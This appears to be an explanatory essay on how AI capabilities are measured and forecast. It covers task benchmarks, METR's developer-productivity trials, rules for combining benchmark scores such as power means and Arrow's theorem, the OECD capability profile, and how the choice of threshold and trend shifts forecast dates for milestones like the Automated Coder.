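Graders also answer different questions in the two benchmarks. A grader may prefer the model's report to the expert's without finding it good enough to send to a client, or prefer the expert's and still find the model's usable. Neither percentage is the share of paid work that AI can do. An accountant who wants help with spreadsheets would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio from the Remote Labor Index.

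### Whether success on tasks predicts output

If models can do a developer's tasks, one would expect them to make developers faster. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The best models at the time were doing well on software benchmarks, so someone who relied on those results would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed up this group's work.

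One likely reason is that passing a test is easier than satisfying the people who run a project. METR later found that maintainers would not have accepted many AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-Bench. Checking and repairing such a change may take a developer longer than writing it themselves.

METR then repeated the trial with newer models. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models do speed developers up, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

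That last judgment is based on a selection problem. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The remaining tasks were therefore the ones on which AI helped least.

The individual task had also stopped working as a unit of measurement, because many developers now run several AI agents at once. Suppose a developer sets three agents to work on three tasks and all three finish two hours later. Each task took two hours, but the developer completed one every 40 minutes on average. A trial that times individual tasks would miss this gain, along with any benefit that developers took in the form of less tiring work.

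METR now regards this kind of trial as unreliable and is exploring other methods, such as analysing transcripts of developers' sessions with AI agents. The two trials are still good evidence that success on tasks and output should be measured separately. The effect on output depends on how people use the models, and that changed within a year.

### Who chooses the tasks

When people argue from specific tasks, each side can choose evidence that supports its view. In late 2025, an optimist could cite GDPval and a sceptic could cite the Remote Labor Index without either saying anything false. People today can choose in the same way between the 32 mathematical problems and Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

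Researchers can limit this by sampling tasks from a list that nobody in the debate compiled, as OpenAI did when it started from government statistics on occupations. They can also publish every attempt, including the failures. Two people who disagree can each nominate half the tasks before either of them sees a result. This takes little effort and also requires each side to say what would change its mind.

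Even a carefully sampled set of tasks leaves out some kinds of work. GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on confidential personal data, proprietary software, unwritten know-how or talking to other people. An occupation can be included even if up to 40% of its tasks are non-digital. A good score on GDPval would therefore not mean that AI could do $3 trillion worth of work a year, which is what workers in the 44 occupations earn in total.

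More detailed results also require more data. The 220 tasks that experts graded include only five from each occupation, so doing one more task successfully raises an occupation's result by 20 percentage points. A law firm that wanted to know how well a model does legal work would have to test it on many more legal tasks.

### How much evidence a list contains

A long list of successes can amount to much less evidence than it seems. Suppose that success on the listed tasks has a common cause that other work lacks, such as heavy training on programming. If the results on n tasks all correlate with each other at r, their average is only as informative about other work as the average of

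n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent tasks. For some typical values, this gives:

| Correlation between tasks | 20 tasks are worth | 100 tasks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Lizka guessed that twenty benchmarks are worth three independent ones, which would be true if the correlation between them were only 0.3. Adding more tasks of the same kind hardly helps, since even a million tasks with that correlation would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones. A few tasks that developers have not trained for would add more information than hundreds of extra programming tasks.

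A pass rate on a set of tasks is also a total, and it can hide as much as an index does. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for First Proof to grade AI systems' answers to ten problems. Across four systems, seven of the problems got a passing grade. One system could have solved all seven, or the passes could be spread over all four systems, with the best solving only two. Someone who can use only one system needs each system's result on each problem.

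### Work that is hard to score

Some of the work that people care about most has no clear test of success. For example, a program can check writing for grammar and range of vocabulary, and AI models have become very good at both, but readers disagree about whether the writing has become much better. If developers train models on the parts that a program can check, the scores will rise even if readers don't enjoy the result.

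Expert judgment is an alternative, but it is slow and experts disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues needed 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour, so evaluating one model would take one person about a year of full-time work. Two experts who graded the same pair of deliverables agreed only 71% of the time.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The grader makes frequent testing affordable, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. Because human grading is expensive, evaluators lean towards programming and mathematics, so lists of tasks tend to be longest and most reliable where AI is strongest.

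## Combining task results into a summary

When two models attempt the same list of tasks, each usually does better on some of them. Turning the results into a single number or ranking requires a formula, called an aggregation rule. Most benchmarks use the ordinary average, but Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

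### The power mean

A formula called the weighted power mean covers most of the usual choices:

M = (Σ w × x^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here x is a model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and w is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The exponent ρ (rho) controls how much a good result on one task can make up for a bad result on another.

If ρ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted tasks is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst score counts. Two imaginary models show the difference:

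| Rule | ρ | Specialist (0.90 and 0.10) | All-rounder (0.45 and 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | approaching −∞ | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The specialist wins only on the arithmetic mean. The all-rounder wins once ρ drops below about 0.87, so even a slight penalty for unevenness is enough to change the order. The all-rounder also wins on the arithmetic mean if the first task counts for less than 47% of the total instead of half.

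Each rule also makes an assumption about units. The arithmetic mean treats 10 percentage points on one task as worth 10 points on another, even if the second task is much harder. The geometric mean treats a doubling on one task as worth a doubling on another, so going from 1% to 2% counts for as much as going from 45% to 90%. One advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying all the scores on a task by a constant never changes the ranking, so someone could combine dollars earned with problems solved without deciding how many dollars a problem is worth. But every score needs a true zero, and a single score of zero makes the whole result zero.

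### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean to measure how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, to reward breadth, and a total of 100 means AGI.

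| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say the total covers cognitive abilities rather than economically valuable know-how, so it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

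In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the equal weights with the example of a hypothetical AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. It would earn 9 points for these two abilities, but Reynolds doubts that a system can be generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten scores but changes the rule for combining them. Fourati argues that an average lets strengths compensate for serious weaknesses, whereas general intelligence requires adequate ability in everything essential. Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the original.

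| ρ | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all ρ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati prefers the last row as a summary. That row makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller in points (17 instead of 31) but larger as a multiple, since the score more than triples instead of roughly doubling.

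The 16% for GPT-5 is hard to defend. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of a full score. Using one thousandth would give 31%, and one billionth would give 8%, and nothing about GPT-5 makes one millionth the right choice. The 24% depends on the same choice because it averages over results like this one.

The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would go from 16% to 39%. Going from 1% to 100% would only add the same 23-point increase again. Fourati considers a possible successor that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. On the published scores, its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with GPT-5's 16%.

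Fourati supports the stricter summary by comparing it with other tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard abstract puzzles, which is closer to the stricter summary's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a share of puzzles solved and a mean of ten abilities measure different things, and the puzzle designers could have brought the two numbers closer together or further apart by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

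A better test of the rule is to apply it to people. Without the artificial floor, a deaf adult who scored 100% on the other nine abilities would have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would say this person lacks general intelligence. Being unable to form new memories is far more disabling because it would stop someone from learning a job. Whether a zero on one ability should bring the total close to zero therefore depends on the ability, but equal-weighted averages and geometric means treat all abilities the same.

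The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for one of that ability's five parts, working out unstated rules from feedback. Combining the five parts by a geometric mean lowers the 70% to 19% with their published weights and to 5% with equal weights. With fine enough categories, almost every test-taker would have a zero somewhere.

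Later totals on these ten abilities are scarce. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. It sorts eight of the abilities into two groups, roughly knowledge and reasoning, and leaves out seeing and hearing.

Fourati did apply the same approach to newer models, using 17 benchmark scores that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Those scores give the following means:

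| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first under every rule, but the order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the rule. Their order changes because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can navigate a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without this benchmark, GPT-5.1 would be ahead on the geometric mean as well. The 3.5% score matters to a company that wants a model to operate its software, but not to one that wants help with chemistry.

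### When every step has to work

Some jobs succeed only if every step does. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, its chance of finishing the job without an error is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. The average step score rises by 4 percentage points, while the share of jobs finished without an error more than doubles.

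The geometric mean is the right average for work like this because it always ranks models in the same order as the product of their success rates on the steps. In a job that needs both tasks from the first example, the specialist succeeds 9% of the time (0.90 × 0.10) and the all-rounder 22.5% of the time.

The calculation can underestimate how many jobs a model will complete. If the same hidden weakness causes most of the model's errors, they will cluster in a few jobs, and the model will complete more of the others. Checking for mistakes helps even more. If the model notices every failed step and can retry it once, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than scoring higher on the individual steps.

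Economists have applied the same idea to whole firms. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It models a firm's output as depending on the quality of its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of good work on the others. Weak-link models go further, with the worst task limiting output.

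Tasks are complements if doing one of them better makes the others more valuable. Economists often describe how strongly they complement each other with the same formula as the power mean, where x is the amount of each kind of work and M is total output. Imagine an office where AI makes half the work 100 times as productive and leaves the other half unchanged. If nobody moves between the two halves, total output changes as follows:

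| ρ | Total output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 times |
| Approaching 0 | 10 times |
| −1 | 1.98 times |
| Approaching −∞ | No change |

The AI is the same in every row, but the economic effect ranges from nothing to a fiftyfold increase. In the last row, the office could still benefit by moving staff out of the automated half. If those staff were equally good at the other half, output would nearly double.

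Nobody knows the right ρ for the whole economy, and there may not be one. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses a single constant value. Its description calls this quite a simplification, since AI and human labour probably complement each other in some work and replace each other in other work, in proportions that change over time.

The order of tasks matters too, and no power mean takes it into account. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on the O-ring theory and adds the cost of handing work between people and AI. Suppose AI can do two of the four steps in processing an insurance claim. If these are the first two, the claim changes hands once. If they are the first and third, it changes hands three times. A task-by-task score would be two out of four in both cases, but the second arrangement could easily cost more than it saves.

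### When tasks are alternatives

Tasks are substitutes when success on one makes up for failure on another. If the two tasks in the first example were different ways of breaking into a network, and the attempts were independent, the specialist would get in 91% of the time and the all-rounder 72.5%, whereas the all-rounder would do better at a job that needs both tasks. Someone assessing how dangerous a model is should therefore look at its best route into the network, then multiply the success rates of the steps along that route.

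The arithmetic mean suits work in which each success is valuable on its own. A translation agency that sells French and German translations to different customers can add up the revenue from both. If a model's success rate in each language is weighted by that language's share of the agency's orders, the average is the share of orders the model can handle.

A model's weakness also matters less when users can give the task to another model. An employer who used the specialist for the first task and the all-rounder for the second would finish 45% of the jobs that need both, twice as many as with the all-rounder alone, so judging each model by its worst score would be a mistake here. Weak memory also matters less if a company can store notes outside the model and supply them when needed, although Reynolds regards such methods as faking persistence.

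Evaluators can avoid choosing a rule for combining step scores by testing the finished job, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects, because the result already reflects all the steps together. But a failed project doesn't show which steps went wrong, and a model can improve on most of the steps for a year without finishing any more projects.

### How much each task counts

The choice of categories sets the weights even when nobody intends it to. Suppose model X scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in writing, and model Y scores 50% and 74%. Y has the higher average, 62% to 60%. If the designers split mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each model scores the same on both as it did on mathematics, X has the higher average, 67% to 58%.

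The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness, even though it doesn't average scores. In the fit that Ho and colleagues used, each model's score on each benchmark adds one term to the total error, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the index.

Designers divide real benchmarks in different ways. Epoch AI counts FrontierMath as two benchmarks in the index because it treats the hardest tier separately, but it counts MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, as one. To avoid one kind of double counting, Epoch uses only the revised score in the fit when a model has taken both the original and revised versions of FrontierMath.

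One remedy is to make similar benchmarks share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes weights that resist duplication. With two identical benchmarks and one unrelated one, for example, the duplicates would get 25% each and the third would get 50%. A follow-up, *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), lists four principles behind this approach:

- Every benchmark gets some weight.
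- Benchmarks in equivalent positions get equal weights.
- A tiny change in a benchmark changes the weights only slightly.
- A new benchmark affects only the weights of those similar to it.

These requirements are sensible, but someone first has to define how similar two benchmarks are. Using the correlation between models' scores could produce badly wrong weights. Scores on law and mathematics tests correlate strongly across AI models, so a formula based on correlation could treat the two tests as near-duplicates and give them too little weight for anyone who needs both.

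Another approach bases the weights on the work people do. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance that give more weight to capabilities used more often in each field's real tasks. This gives the weights a clear meaning, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. Emergency landings, for example, take up very little of a pilot's time but are a critical part of the job.

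### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

If scores on different tasks have no common unit, it may seem safer to use only the models' ranking on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. A common rule is the win rate, or how often a model beats another on a task.

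They give an example with nine tasks. At first there are three models, here called J, K and L, and then a fourth model, N, joins them:

| Number of tasks | Order before N joins, best first | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | J, K, L | J, K, N, L |
| 3 | K, L, J | K, N, L, J |
| 2 | L, J, K | L, J, K, N |

Before N joins, J and K each win 10 comparisons and L wins 7, so J and K tie for first. After N joins, K has 19 wins and J has 16, so K leads. (The paper prints 17 for J, but the rankings give 16.) Nothing about J or K has changed, including their order on each task.

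Comparing J and K directly would avoid this, because N plays no part in that comparison. But J beats K on six of the nine tasks, K beats L on seven, and L beats J on five, so the majority results form a cycle and there is no best model.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule escapes every problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem covers any rule that turns the orders on several tasks into one overall ranking of three or more models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

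- It gives a consistent ranking, without circles, whatever the orders on the tasks are.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task always decides the result.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because scores contain more information than rankings. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on another, which is the assumption that rankings were supposed to avoid. Evaluators have to either accept a ranking that can change when an unrelated model is added or defend a choice of how much a point on each task should count.

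### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily real benchmark rankings change. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls the models' expected scores on that task closer together without changing their order. They then searched for the mix of replacements that changed the overall ranking most.

| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks (0 = none, 1 = as if random) | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum possible |
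|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

OpenLLM covers common sense, mathematics and science questions, and one of its 100 models moved by about 85 places in the ranking. GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of language tasks that are more alike. Across the benchmarks that average scores, those whose tasks disagreed more also had a larger share of model pairs that swapped order, with a correlation of 0.96. A benchmark is most stable when all its tasks agree, but then any one of them would give the same ranking.

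These are worst cases. Adding noise to a task has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight, and the search could cut some weights about a hundredfold. Few evaluators would disagree that much. The study shows that the choice of weights can change the ranking a lot on diverse benchmarks, but not that ordinary disagreements about weights would move a model by 85 places.

Later work is more hopeful about rankings, though it also shows how majority voting can fail to produce one. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) rank models by several measures, such as accuracy, speed and output length, and count each ranking as a vote. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. By majority vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The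 researchers searched through combinations of measures and found circular results like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They then checked how often such circles occur across many choices of models and measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. The ranking was consistent in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

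Circles can't occur if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Arranging them by size can work, if small models do better on speed and larger ones on accuracy. When there is a circle, Gordienko and colleagues advise looking for a model that beats every other one, and publishing a shortlist if there isn't one. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

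Majority voting also limits what developers can gain by adding weak models to a leaderboard, since the order of two models depends only on their own results. Developers can still train a model for particular tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the fewest tasks on which a model's results would have to change for it to reach the top. If a model matches or beats a rival on 6 of 16 tasks, improving on two more would draw it level with that rival, but to reach the top it has to do the same against every other model at once.

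Voters can also be people with different needs. Suppose 70% of a leaderboard's users write software and 30% write fiction. The top five places could all go to programming models, even if every fiction writer prefers the model in sixth place to all five. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that no large group of users should prefer a lower-placed model to every model at the top. The size at which a group counts as large shrinks as the list of top places gets longer. Using votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, the paper shows that the standard ranking method can break this rule in practice.

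### A profile without a total

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, chose not to combine the nine scales of its AI Capability Indicators into a total score. The indicators came out in 2025 after five years of work. Some scales cover mental abilities, such as language, problem solving, creativity and memory, while others cover dealing with people, vision, object manipulation and robotics. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 means full human ability. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and 25 others reviewed them. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that the OECD released the indicators as a beta version for consultation.

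The main reason for the project was that policymakers can't interpret benchmark scores. According to the OECD, even AI researchers don't know how these scores relate to what a system can do in real situations. A description like "level 3 in vision" is easier to use, and separate scales keep a strength in language from hiding a weakness in manipulation. A school system revising its curriculum can look up only the abilities it teaches.

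However, readers can say that one system is better overall only if it is at least as good on all nine scales. If the scales were unrelated and there were no ties, only one pair of systems in 256 would meet this condition. More pairs meet it in practice because abilities tend to rise together, but readers will often be unable to rank systems that are close in ability.

The pace of progress is even harder to judge from the profile. Suppose AI moves up one level in language in one year, and one level each in vision and problem solving the next. Nobody has shown that these steps are equal, so two of them may not be more progress than one. Each scale also has only five levels, so AI could improve a great deal for years without reaching the next one.

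People who need a single number will therefore make one. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD itself has since matched the nine scales to the requirements of different occupations and introduced an AI Capability Gap Index. This is easier to justify than a general total, because an occupation gives a reason to weight some abilities more than others, but the index still needs a rule for combining them. An electrician's job might require level 4 in manipulation, and if AI is at level 2, exceeding the job's language requirement would not enable it to wire a house.

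Publishers could let readers choose the rule for combining results. Fourati recommends reporting the ordinary average together with a stricter measure, so that a large gap between them reveals uneven performance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators also release each model's answer to every question. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. With this kind of data, a law firm can apply its own weights, and a sceptic can check whether a model's lead disappears when ρ drops from 1 to 0.8.

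## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

People who plan around AI need dates as well as scores. Forecasters often get from one to the other in four steps:

1. Choose a scale.
2. Extend its trend into the future.
3. Name a level on the scale that stands for some important change.
4. Read off the date when the trend reaches that level.

AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, starts its *AI Futures Model* (2025) by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. It then guesses which horizon would let AI do all of a leading company's coding, and adjusts the date for factors such as slower growth in computing power. Past data can guide part of this forecast, but it also depends on a judgment about how the scale relates to the world, which extending the trend doesn't test.

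### From 27 hours to a work month

Take the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and suppose a forecaster decides that the level that matters is one work month, or 167 hours. The wait is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

The threshold is 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches the threshold in about nine and a half months, in early September 2027. If each doubling takes seven months, which is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the horizon reaches it in about 18 months, around the start of June 2028.

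An error in the current horizon has a fairly small effect on a forecast. If human timing errors made every horizon 2.3 times too long, the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered, the forecast would need 1.2 more doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. Using horizons from real work makes a bigger difference. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolations of METR's chart and OpenAI's own work would add five doublings, or 18 months, even if horizons in real work doubled as fast as those on benchmarks.

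All of these dates are for a 167-hour horizon, and its effects are a separate question. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That would follow only if most of those workers' jobs consisted of tasks like METR's and employers could cope with a model that fails half the time, and the chart provides no evidence about either condition.

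### Which horizon to wait for

The AI Futures Project's milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used to think this required an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Other estimates from the group have gone as high as 125 years.

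Starting from 27 hours, and counting 2,000 hours in a work year, the formula gives these waits in months:

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| One work year | 22 | 43 | 17 |
| Three work years | 28 | 55 | 20 |
| 125 work years | 47 | 92 | 27 |

The table uses 50% horizons, but the group's thresholds are for 80% success. Current horizons are shorter at 80%, so the group's milestones would come later than the table shows. If the doubling time is constant, the gaps between the rows are still the same for any starting horizon. Raising the threshold from three years to 125 years delays the date by 19 months at the current pace and by just over three years at the older pace.

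Kokotajlo's revision equals 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he now uses. It was a reasonable response to working with a better model, but it means that Opus 4.6 brought his date forward in two ways, by extending the trend and by leading him to lower the threshold. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

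### A trend that speeds up

In the last column of the table, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so no threshold is more than three years away. AI Futures Project favours a curve of this general kind. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, whereas a horizon with a fixed doubling time always remains finite.

Todd describes a common argument that this might happen because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior developer who can finish multi-week tasks with little supervision isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project for years.

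The objection is a good reason to doubt that longer tasks only require using the same skills for longer. The argument about tasks of every length is stronger, but it shows only that the trend must bend at some point, and current data can hardly show when. The accelerating and steady curves reach tasks of one work month less than a month apart, but they reach tasks of 125 work years 20 months apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the setting for this bend could move the AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

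Even past doublings of the time horizon may not have been equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

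A trend that includes the period when models crossed this easy stretch could overstate the speed of later progress. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, which gives some support to extrapolating from 27 hours. But a work month is much longer than most of the tasks, and models could meet another easy or hard stretch before reaching that length.

### Epoch's forecast for October 2028

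In 2025 Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability index three years ahead. The best model, GPT-5, was at 2.65 on their original scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. They forecast a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, although three years at that rate would give 4.3. To make this easier to interpret, they compared the increase to three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also converted the forecast score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

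They don't say how long a week is. Seventeen working weeks are 680 hours, and 17 calendar weeks are 2,856 hours. Their formula converts 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks, so neither reading exactly matches 17 weeks. The two readings of "week" are two doublings apart, which is more than seven months at the current pace.

The forecast has closely predicted both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon for a year, though most of the forecast period is still to come. On Epoch's current scale, the forecast is a straight line from 150 to about 190, which implies a score of 159 to 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The same line implies a time horizon of 23 to 33 hours in October 2026, and METR reported 27 hours in November.

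When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index, but Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and other agentic tasks. He thought the existing trend would lead to something like artificial general intelligence in three to four years, while an acceleration would lead to it in one to two, so someone relying on Anthropic's index might have expected it sooner. The outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two indexes did not measure Mythos independently.

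### Coding speed and revenue

Because of their doubts about time horizons, Lifland and colleagues added two other measures in August. Their favourite is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

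Here the threshold matters little. Raising it to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The current value matters much more:

| Current uplift | Source | Date when uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from METR's study of developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

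Subtracting 1 from uplift also changes the forecast. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. If that pace continued, uplift minus 1 would reach its threshold in about five months, but uplift itself would take about ten, even though the survey results and the threshold are the same. Lifland and colleagues assume a slower pace, partly because an unusually strong model raised the second figure.

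The other new measure is revenue. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies had about $20 billion in revenue, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, a large part of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Dollars are a clear unit, but every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. The group is also unsure how much revenue would show that general AI had arrived.

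All three measures gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Eli Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because each one only sets a threshold within the same larger model. The forecasters' own medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

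### Tasks, occupations and discoveries

Surveys ask people for dates directly, so the wording of the question sets the threshold. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could replace people in every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. AI Futures Project notes that the answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability.

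In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

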